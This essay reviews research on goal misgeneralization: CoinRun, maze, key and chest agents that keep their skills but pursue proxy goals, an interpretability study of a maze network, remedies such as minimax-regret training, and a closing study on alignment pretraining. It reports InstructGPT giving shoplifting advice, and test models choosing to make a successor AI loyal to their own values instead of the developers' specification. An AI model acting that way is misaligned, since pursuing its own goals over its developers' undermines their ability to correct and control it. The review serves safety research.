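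### Shortcuts in language and vision-language models

Large pretrained models are trained on far more varied data than these classifiers, but further training can still introduce shortcuts. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on nine datasets with a misleading pattern in either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from both good and bad answers. The table gives average accuracy on wider test data for four of the patterns.

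| Misleading pattern | Fine-tuning, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred response to a question about a document is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| The answer is always in the last 70% of the document | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Right answers about a document always contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
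| Answers to maths problems are always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

More misleading data greatly reduced accuracy in one case, had little effect in most, and apparently improved it in another. No training method was consistently the most robust. The small changes are hard to interpret because the tests measured only whether answers were correct. A model that had learned to put a needless date in every answer would score just as well if the rest was right, so accuracy could stay level while the model picked up the habit the experiment was meant to detect.

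In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts that models had already acquired. They started with questions about real images that GPT-4o had got wrong, and picked out 124 in which a misleading feature seemed to be the cause. For example, a model might say it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. To check the cause, the researchers generated new images with and without the feature, and kept a case only if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models.

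They then tested 15 models from spring 2025 or earlier. The best scored 37.9 per cent on the original images, below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. All 15 scored between 64 and 85 per cent on ordinary questions from the same sources. Scores below chance are not so surprising here, because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models often make the same mistakes. On the generated images with the misleading feature, the best model scored 51.5 per cent.

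Training on examples of this kind helped a great deal, even with types of misleading feature that were not in the training data. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on the original images, but fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues take the fall as a sign that models rely on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. It could also mean that the model had learned a new shortcut, which was to reject whatever the most obvious cue suggested. This would have worked well in training, where that cue always pointed to a wrong answer, and on the held-out misleading images, but badly on ordinary questions, where the cue is usually right. With ordinary questions mixed into the training data, the model scored 64.8 per cent on the misleading images and 74.5 per cent on the ordinary questions.

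## Reinforcement learning agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

Unlike a classifier, an agent keeps acting, so researchers can observe what its rule leads it to do. Langosco and colleagues did this with Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, too many to memorise, and the agents saw only the pixels on the screen. They then changed one feature of the game and tested the agents without further training.

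### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past pits and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game as a test of how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, had already put the coin at the far right. An agent could therefore get excellent scores on unfamiliar levels of the standard game whether it had learned to get the coin or to go right.

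Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random places in the level. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the far end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), a team from the company Aligned AI, replicated the experiment in *CoinRun* and show an agent repeatedly jumping against the end wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

In a talk on their work, Langosco and colleagues compared this with a capability failure in the same game. When they changed the contrast of the agent's input images, it could no longer play competently. The contrast change impaired the agent's view of the whole level, while moving the coin didn't affect anything it needed to run and jump.

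### Does the agent ignore the coin completely?

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues calculated how many coins their agent would have touched if the coins had been invisible. The agent missed visible coins less often than this baseline predicted, so seeing a coin seems to have affected its behavior somewhat.

Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison with CoinRun agents that they trained using a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. The agents scored almost the same with visible and invisible coins, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident. Armstrong and colleagues compared their agent with a script that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and the script in 55.50 per cent.

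The script is the weaker comparison because it differs from the agent in skill as well as in goal. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the agent may have picked up a few more coins because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Making the coin invisible leaves the agent's skills unchanged and removes only the thing it might be looking for. The two teams that did this got different results, which could reflect a real difference between their agents, since they used different algorithms and networks. In both experiments, however, the agents usually ran past the coin. Where the coin had some effect, the agent resembles the classifiers that give some weight to both the animal and the background.

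### Two proxies in one agent

The training method in these experiments, PPO, uses a network with two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. After training, the agent plays using only the actor.

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. Estimating value this way worked in the training levels, where a reward always followed soon after the end wall came into view.

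If the actor had learned the same target as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the end wall. The researchers tested this with levels in which the character could pass through that wall. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before it, but the agent walked through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The intended goal was the coin, the critic's target was the wall, and the actor just moved right. In training, all three led to the same behaviour because the coin was beside the wall and no level continued beyond it.

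Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, even though both use the same image-processing layers. The critic only makes estimates, and those beyond the wall may be low just because its training never included that part of a level. Still, an engineer who tried to infer the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall. Even if a critic valued coins correctly, the actor might not go to them. Similarly, one part of the delivery robot's network might rate the end of the corridor highest, while the part that steers keeps driving if someone opens a doorway in the end wall.

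### Cheese, gems and keys

In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner and then put the cheese in random places. The mouse still found its way through the new mazes, but it went to the top right corner.

Position could not serve as a proxy in their next experiment, because the target in training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It occasionally got stuck, but otherwise it chose the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. (The count leaves out mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.)

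This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in its training showed which they meant. Agents also don't always prefer colour to shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports that shape tended to matter more for agents trained to reach a single kind of object in a different kind of maze. Image size may partly explain the difference. The cheese mazes in Procgen can be 25 squares wide in an image 64 pixels wide, which leaves under three pixels per square and makes shapes hard to see. The later study used mazes eight squares wide in images 128 pixels wide.

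In the last game, the agent earns a reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching because it would open a chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless and fetching them only delayed the reward.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.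 This failure is milder than the one in CoinRun, because the agent still opened chests. It shows that a means to the intended goal can become a proxy for that goal, even when the means earns no reward by itself.

### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that other researchers had built for another purpose, which was to study how agents learn by watching each other. This is the agent that follows a partner through coloured spheres. In training, its partner always knew the right order but sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. It received rewards only for its own visits to the right spheres and never for following. (Training also included a separate exercise in predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner easier to track.)

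The agent kept following its partner even when the partner used a wrong order. In the matching capability failure, where the agent's view was upside down, it got stuck. The agent's inputs included its own past rewards, so it had information that something was wrong the whole time it followed the wrong partner.

The designers wanted the agent to notice the penalties, leave its partner and find the right order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues list the agent's skills as moving through the world and imitating others, neither of which is the ability to work out an unknown order alone. By their definition, a case is goal misgeneralization only if the system could quickly learn to do what its designers wanted, and they leave some doubt about whether this agent could.

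### When the agent's own success changes the conditions

Shah and colleagues used two small grid worlds in which the agent could cause the distribution shift itself, unlike the experiments described so far, in which the researchers changed the conditions.

The first world contains apples and monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point if a monster catches it. Shields are worth no points, but if an agent with a shield meets a monster, both the shield and the monster disappear. Shah and colleagues trained some agents in rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. They then let these agents play for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters early, but they kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step rounds. They did not switch entirely to shields, so Shah and colleagues place their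 behaviour partway along a range from "shields when there are monsters" to "shields always".

The other world has up to ten trees, and the agent earns a point for each one it cuts down. When n trees are left, the chance of a new one growing at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

with a minimum of one in a million. This gives about 29 per cent with nine trees standing, 22 per cent with five and 9 per cent with one. An agent that usually keeps nine trees standing can therefore cut down about 29 every 100 steps, but one that keeps a single tree can cut down only about nine. An agent that cuts down the last tree will wait a million steps, on average, for another.

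The agent in this world never stops learning. At first it rarely managed to cut down a tree, and any improvement in skill earned it more reward. As it got better, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and its reward fell almost to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when few were left. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.

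The tree-cutting agent is a small-scale example of the worry that growing competence takes a system into situations where nobody has tested its goal. While the agent was clumsy, "cut down trees sustainably" and "cut down trees as fast as possible" required the same improvements. Only a skilled agent could make trees scarce enough for the two goals to conflict. Another possible interpretation is that the agent lacked knowledge rather than the right goal, since it had hardly ever seen a world with few trees and could not have learned how slowly they grow back there. The failure corrected itself because the reward continued and the trees could recover, neither of which is guaranteed outside a simulation.

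### A language model that asks needless questions

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic without training it for the task. Their prompt described a computer that asks for the value of any unknown variable and then gives the answer. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns, as in j + o − 6.

Gopher handled new problems with one or three unknowns correctly, apart from some arithmetic errors. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, was told 6, and answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. The written instructions did not require this, but all ten examples were consistent with it. The case is harmless and the model is old, but it shows that a few examples in a prompt can leave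 a goal as ambiguous as millions of training steps in a video game.

Their last case is less certain. InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to give informative answers even when they are harmful, because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But the developers had told their raters to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so the raters may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the reward was wrong and the model learned what was rewarded. Checking that the reward was correct is much harder with human raters than in a game where the designer can confirm that only coins earn points.

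### Is the intended target still represented inside?

An agent might go to the wrong place because its network has no information about the right one, or because the network has the information but the agent acts on something else. Researchers have examined the networks of the maze and CoinRun agents to find out which.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines another of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 area at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested the agent on about 5,200 mazes where the cheese was outside that area and the agent had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

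The agent was more likely to choose the cheese over the corner when the cheese was close to the corner or to the point where the two paths split. Three measures of distance predicted its choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. One was the straight-line distance from that point to the cheese, which seems to have mattered even when the path length was the same. An ideal maze-solver would ignore straight-line distance, since the mouse cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the circumstances.

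About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the image) that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The mouse's preferred move at the crucial square changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Sometimes the mouse ignored the change, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

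Mini and colleagues say these channels represent a goal. The channels could equally record where the cheese is, with the decision about whether to go there made later in the network. One of their results fits this reading. When they measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's internal activity and subtracted that change, the mouse often behaved as it did when the cheese was hidden. Either way, the network located the cheese and still sent the mouse elsewhere in many mazes.

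The post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines channels near the end of the same network. High values in one channel make the mouse go up, and in mazes like those in training, they also reliably indicate that the cheese is in that direction. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of cases where the channel was high, but it usually missed the cheese. Switching the channel off raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. However, the cheese in those mazes was in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful. Weakening any push upwards might have helped, so the result does not show that the change would improve the agent in general.

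The CoinRun agent seems to be different. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent of this kind hand control to an expert in unfamiliar situations. To see how well this could work, they trained two programs to decide when the expert should take over. One took the screen as input and called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal activity, from the second-to-last layer, and called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges.

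Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This is plausible, because coins were often on ledges and the agent may have learned to detect ledges instead, but it is not proven. Training could explain the contrast with the maze agent, which had to see the cheese to find it within the 5 × 5 area, whereas the CoinRun agent could get every coin by going right. Mini and colleagues report that agents trained with the cheese in a single square, or in a 2 × 2 area, did not pursue it outside the top right of the maze.

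If the CoinRun agent, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, has no representation of the coin, it resembles the delivery robot with the black-and-white camera. In that case, quick tuning might not make the agent go to the coin, so its behavior might be a capability failure under a strict reading of Shah and colleagues' definition, although they count it as goal misgeneralization.

Trinh and colleagues also tried having the agent call the expert when it was uncertain, but calling the expert at random moments worked better. The agent rarely called for help when it came across the coin. It was most uncertain after it had already made its mistake, when it reached the far wall and the level did not end.

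### What a demonstration can and cannot establish

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the shift, which weakens the results as evidence about AI systems in general. They looked for something that had always accompanied the reward and then separated the two. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence about how likely it is in practice. The sphere-following agent is better evidence of that likelihood because nobody had trained it to fail, but someone still had to think of giving it a bad partner.

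Suppose the delivery robot's training buildings had 200 features in common, and researchers publish four examples in which changing one of them sent the robot to the wrong place. If the researchers tried changing all 200, the failure rate is 2 per cent, but if they tried only those four, it could be very high. The published examples would be the same in either case. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the rate directly by varying the features that stayed fixed in training, one at a time, and counting how many changes lead the system to a wrong goal.

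The failure has recurred across experiments, however. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour when they retrained their agents from different random starting points, and other teams have reproduced the CoinRun failure with their own agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that standard training also led to wrong goals in new grid worlds, even when a small share of the training levels separated the true goal from the proxy. So the failure can be regular when training strongly favours a proxy and a shift separates that proxy from the true goal. These experiments don't show how often real training and real shifts meet both conditions.

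The experiments are also limited by their small environments. Most of these agents started with random networks and learned a single game. To an untrained network, a coin is a few coloured pixels. People find it strange that an agent would run past one because they know what coins are for in video games. A model that has already learned a great deal about what people want might choose differently between the same two goals, or it might have other proxies that no video game would reveal.

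None of this matters much for the sufficiency claim, because one agent that plays well and goes to the wrong place is enough to refute it. But testing the correlation claim would require a sample of agents and shifts that weren't chosen for their results.

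## What changes the learned goal while the skills stay the same

Changing an agent's training can show more about how its goal and skills are connected than changing the test can. If a small change in training changes the agent's goal but not its skills, the two must depend on different things in the training data. For example, moving the door in a few training buildings might change where the delivery robot stops but not how well it drives.

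### A few coins in other places

Agents in CoinRun had learned to run right because the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Placing it randomly in just 2 per cent, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. Larger shares increased this further.

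The researchers counted a goal failure when an agent missed a randomly placed coin and went to the end of the level, and a skill failure when it died or got stuck and so reached neither. The large change they report is in the rate of goal failures, and they attribute it to the agents learning to pursue the coin. But they measured skill failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. The skill failure rate therefore shows whether an agent could still get through a level, but is weak evidence of whether it could reach a coin in an awkward place.

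All these agents trained on many different layouts. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent needs this variety to learn robust skills, because otherwise it can memorise a sequence of moves. But even 100,000 layouts were not enough to give an agent the right goal. Varying the layout affects how well an agent runs and jumps, but where it goes depends on whether the coin's position varies too.

In the cheese maze, a similar change had a more gradual effect. The researchers widened the top-right area where the cheese could appear during training from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger areas did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the area was quite large. This is probably because an agent loses little by heading for the corner first if the cheese is always near it. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past a coin in the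 middle of a level loses the whole reward.

### When a small share is not enough

The 2 per cent figure does not hold in other games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested three grid worlds where a small share of the training levels separated the true goal from a proxy. In two of them, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless that share was at least about 10 per cent. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough for them to learn the true goal. Agents that learned the wrong goal still did well on ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy on levels that separated it from the true goal.

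A theorem in the same paper shows why rare levels may have no effect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels, and training stops once a policy's average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet this standard. For example, a company might move the red door in 1 per cent of its training buildings and accept any robot within 0.02 points of the best average. A robot that always drives to the end of the corridor loses at most 0.01 points on average, so the company would accept it.

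The theorem shows only that training may produce such a robot. It does not account for which policies a network learns most easily, so it cannot predict the share needed in a particular game.

### Training on one goal after another

Developers often train an AI system in several stages, with different aims in each. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young studied how a goal from an early stage affects what an agent pursues later. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

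The researchers tested every agent in mazes containing two objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. The 24 kinds of object made 276 possible pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will reach one object before the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent. An agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds would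 usually prefer crosses to diamonds.

Goals learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on red crosses. Existing values could also block new ones. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. After training on red diamonds, the agent could already find red crosses by colour, so it gained little from learning their shape. This resembles gradient starvation in classifiers, where one useful feature stops a network from learning another.

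The agents seem to have kept their navigation skills when their goal changed. Their reward usually dropped at the start of the second stage but recovered quickly, and it sometimes did not drop at all if they already pursued a feature of the new goal. This evidence is indirect because the study did not test navigation separately. In the tests, the agents ignored most kinds of object, although agents trained on a wider range of features pursued more kinds. When an agent reaches neither of two objects, it may have failed to navigate to them or it may not be pursuing either.

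### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

Brown and Young also developed latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It gives each colour and shape a value and calculates how training would change those values, without simulating the network's 4.8 million parameters.

An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

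e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training on a goal raises its value towards a ceiling. The ceiling that best fitted the data was 1.43, which corresponds to an 81 per cent chance of reaching the goal. The goal's colour and shape share the increase in proportion to how fast the network learns about each:

increase in a feature's value = (1.43 − goal's current value) × feature's learning speed / sum of the goal's two learning speeds

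The fitted learning speeds were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. For simplicity, suppose that all values start at zero and that learning about one feature does not affect the others.

Training on red diamonds then raises the value of red by 1.43 × 4.5 / 8.0, or 0.80, and the value of diamonds by 0.63. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.80 because it is red, which leaves 0.63 to gain. Red gets 0.21 of this and crosses get 0.42. An agent trained only on red crosses would give crosses a value of 0.95.

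| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamonds only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

All four agents value their latest goal at 1.43, so they would do equally well on the task they last trained on. They differ when the goal is absent. Offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent in the third row would choose the diamond in 55 per cent of the runs where it reached either, although it was last trained on crosses. The agent in the last row would choose the cross in 63 per cent of such runs.

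The full model starts with slightly negative values and allows features to affect each other, so that training on crosses, for example, makes rings less attractive. Its 57 fitted numbers are the same for all 298 agents in this part of the study. (The extra agents had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.) The model correctly identified the object that an agent reached more often in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, or 79.0 per cent when the researchers excluded runs that reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its predictions were nearly as good for training histories left out of the fitting.

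A version of the model that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3 per cent of clear cases, so the first stage matters a good deal. A version that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87.1 per cent. The table shows a real effect of order, but order explains little of the overall variation between agents.

In the model, every agent has the same ceiling, which represents how effectively agents pursue the goals they train on. Only the values of the features depend on an agent's training history. The model's good fit is therefore mild evidence that the agents differed more in what they pursued than in how well they could pursue it.

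### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

In most of Brown and Young's agents, shape affected choices more than colour did. But the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, usually choosing a yellow gem over a red line.

The learned goal seems to depend partly on how easily the network can pick out a particular colour or shape. Neither colour nor shape always determines the goal. The agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, but the one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things. The fitted learning speed for diamonds is lower than those for red and blue. Of the colours and shapes in the training goals, black had the lowest speed, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

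Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the earlier result and found that shrinking the game's images for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed (the starting number that determines the network's initial settings and the order of its training levels). Most of these agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem.

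The likely reason is how computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green grids. A network can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. If it relies on the red grid, it will have trouble detecting a green line and will go to the yellow gem. A network that relies on the green grid can detect the green line but may miss a red one. An apparent preference for colour or shape can therefore depend on which grid the network happened to use.

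A further test partly supported this. The more strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one, the more strongly it tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The preference for green over red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents, so something else also affected their choices.

Brown and Young used larger images and a different network. Each of their colours also occupied a single grid, so none overlapped the way yellow does with red and green. Any of these differences could have made shape more important. They trained each agent with only one random seed, so an individual agent's preferences may be partly due to chance, but averages over many agents are more reliable.

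Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured skill by how many steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 on average and a random one about 96. Many agents with different preferences were equally quick, so their speed doesn't show which object they pursue. But when the choice was between a red line and a green one, the agents that preferred red were somewhat slower, while those that preferred green kept their full speed. Some agents also lost much of their skill when given a blue line. They had trained on yellow, which contains no blue.

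They later trained 512 agents on a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a few agents and found that they agreed would probably have missed such a case.

### Finding the levels that expose a wrong goal

If the informative levels are too rare, a program can look for them by measuring the agent's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best possible score. In the earlier corridor example, a robot that always drives to the end has zero regret in an ordinary training building. In the building with the red door on square 5, it scores 0 when it could have scored 0.656, so its regret is 0.656.

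Minimax-regret training aims to minimize the agent's largest regret. A second program keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, so a robot that ignored red doors would see more and more buildings with the door in an unusual place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum also has an average score within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets later. The result requires that training can include the levels that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is correct in them.

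The researchers tested several approximate versions. In the game with cheese usually in the corner, all of them gave the agent the right goal when 1 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the proxy, while ordinary training needed 10 per cent. The most advanced version also made small edits to useful levels and calculated the best possible score exactly. It largely avoided wrong goals in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

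An exact calculation is seldom possible outside such simple games. The more practical versions estimated the best possible score in a level from the agent's highest score there. This failed in the game with keys and chests because agents rarely got high scores by chance in the levels with few chests. The estimated regret for those levels was too low, so the program chose the wrong levels. The version that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training.

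This method can change skills as well as the goal, because clumsiness also produces regret. A robot that catches on a chair on its way to the red door scores 0.387 instead of 0.656, so the program would also choose buildings with awkwardly placed chairs. Researchers first promoted regret-based training as a way to make skills more robust. But the agents with wrong goals already played well, so most of the improvement in these games probably came from the change of goal.

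### Asking which reward was meant

Minimax-regret training needs the correct reward in unusual levels. Armstrong and colleagues developed a method for CoinRun that works without it. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. A program compared these levels with the training levels and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then looked at one image for each hypothesis and picked the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

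The agent then got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. A cautious version, which tried to satisfy both hypotheses without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.4 per cent. The algorithm that produces the hypotheses is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

These percentages reflect both skill and goal, because an agent can miss a coin by ignoring it or by dying on the way. The clearest sign of a new goal is that the retrained agent turned back from the end wall to fetch a coin it had passed. In one level, the standard agent stayed on the near side of some monsters, while the retrained agent jumped straight to a coin close to them. A new goal could explain this without any gain in skill, because reaching the coin ends the level, so an agent pursuing it doesn't need to get past the monsters safely.

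The extra training was 0.05 per cent as long as the original 200 million steps. This suggests that brief tuning can at least partly redirect a CoinRun agent, which Shah and colleagues require before they call a failure goal misgeneralization.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used feedback from a language model instead of a person. They trained an agent in the cheese maze for two-thirds of the usual time and showed some of its runs to GPT-4. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4's answer noted that the agent might be confusing the cheese with its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its comparisons (a network that predicts which run GPT-4 would choose). The agent finished training in the original mazes, with this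 model supplying the reward.

They repeated this for ten sizes of the area where the cheese could appear. In seven of them, the agent did better than an ordinarily trained agent, with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place. Even a perfect reward model cannot help there, because going to the cheese and going to the corner are the same behaviour in every training maze. Large areas left less room for improvement, since ordinary training already produced a better goal.

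The agent got the maximum reward in the training mazes in every case, so it could still navigate them. Its better results elsewhere therefore came mainly from a change in its goal. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the mazes it was given, but its judgements of whether a run had reached the cheese were 77 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An evaluator can thus help correct an agent's goal without having the agent's skills.

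### Leaving the agent as it is

In their mentor experiment, Trinh and colleagues did not retrain the CoinRun agent, so neither its goal nor its skills changed. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. The mentor's help increased the number of coins collected even when the first agent rarely asked for it.

The researchers also tried a program that called for help when it found unusual patterns in the agent's internal activity. It did about as well as calling at random, and its calls were unrelated to the appearance of a coin. When a program trained on the test levels decided whether the agent or the mentor should act, the two together did better than the mentor alone, so asking for help at the right time could have improved results much more.

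This remedy requires a mentor that already pursues the right goal. It also makes the first agent's goal harder to measure, because the number of coins collected depends on both agents. A tester would have to look at the moves the first agent makes on its own to see that it is still running to the right.

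## How far trained values transfer in language models

The CoinRun agent learned how to run and where to run from the same reward, but a language model's skills and conduct come mostly from different kinds of training. In pretraining, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Reasoning training then rewards it for correct answers to problems in maths, science and programming. Alignment training is separate, and uses examples of good conduct or rewards for it to try to make the model honest, careful and willing to accept correction.

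A language model's skills can easily extend to more situations than its values do, because alignment training covers a narrower range of situations than the training that builds its skills. A delivery robot would be in a similar position if it had learned to drive in a million buildings but had made deliveries in only a few hundred. A model may be able to manage a company's computer systems, for example, even though its alignment training consisted mostly of conversations. The question is how far good conduct carries over from the situations in alignment training to others where the model is just as competent. "Values" here means only a model's tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations, as minimal a notion as a behavioural objective.

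### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn from them how people expect AIs to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether better examples would help. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, they added synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI had a chance to misbehave and chose not to, which made up about 1 per cent of its training text.

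Each model then chose between two actions for an AI assistant. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's present values. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the added documents 9 per cent. On questions from AI safety textbooks, which had no matching documents, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent. A large gap remained after both models had learned to hold conversations. The added documents also lowered the average score on seven capability tests by two to four points, so in this case better conduct came with slightly weaker skills.

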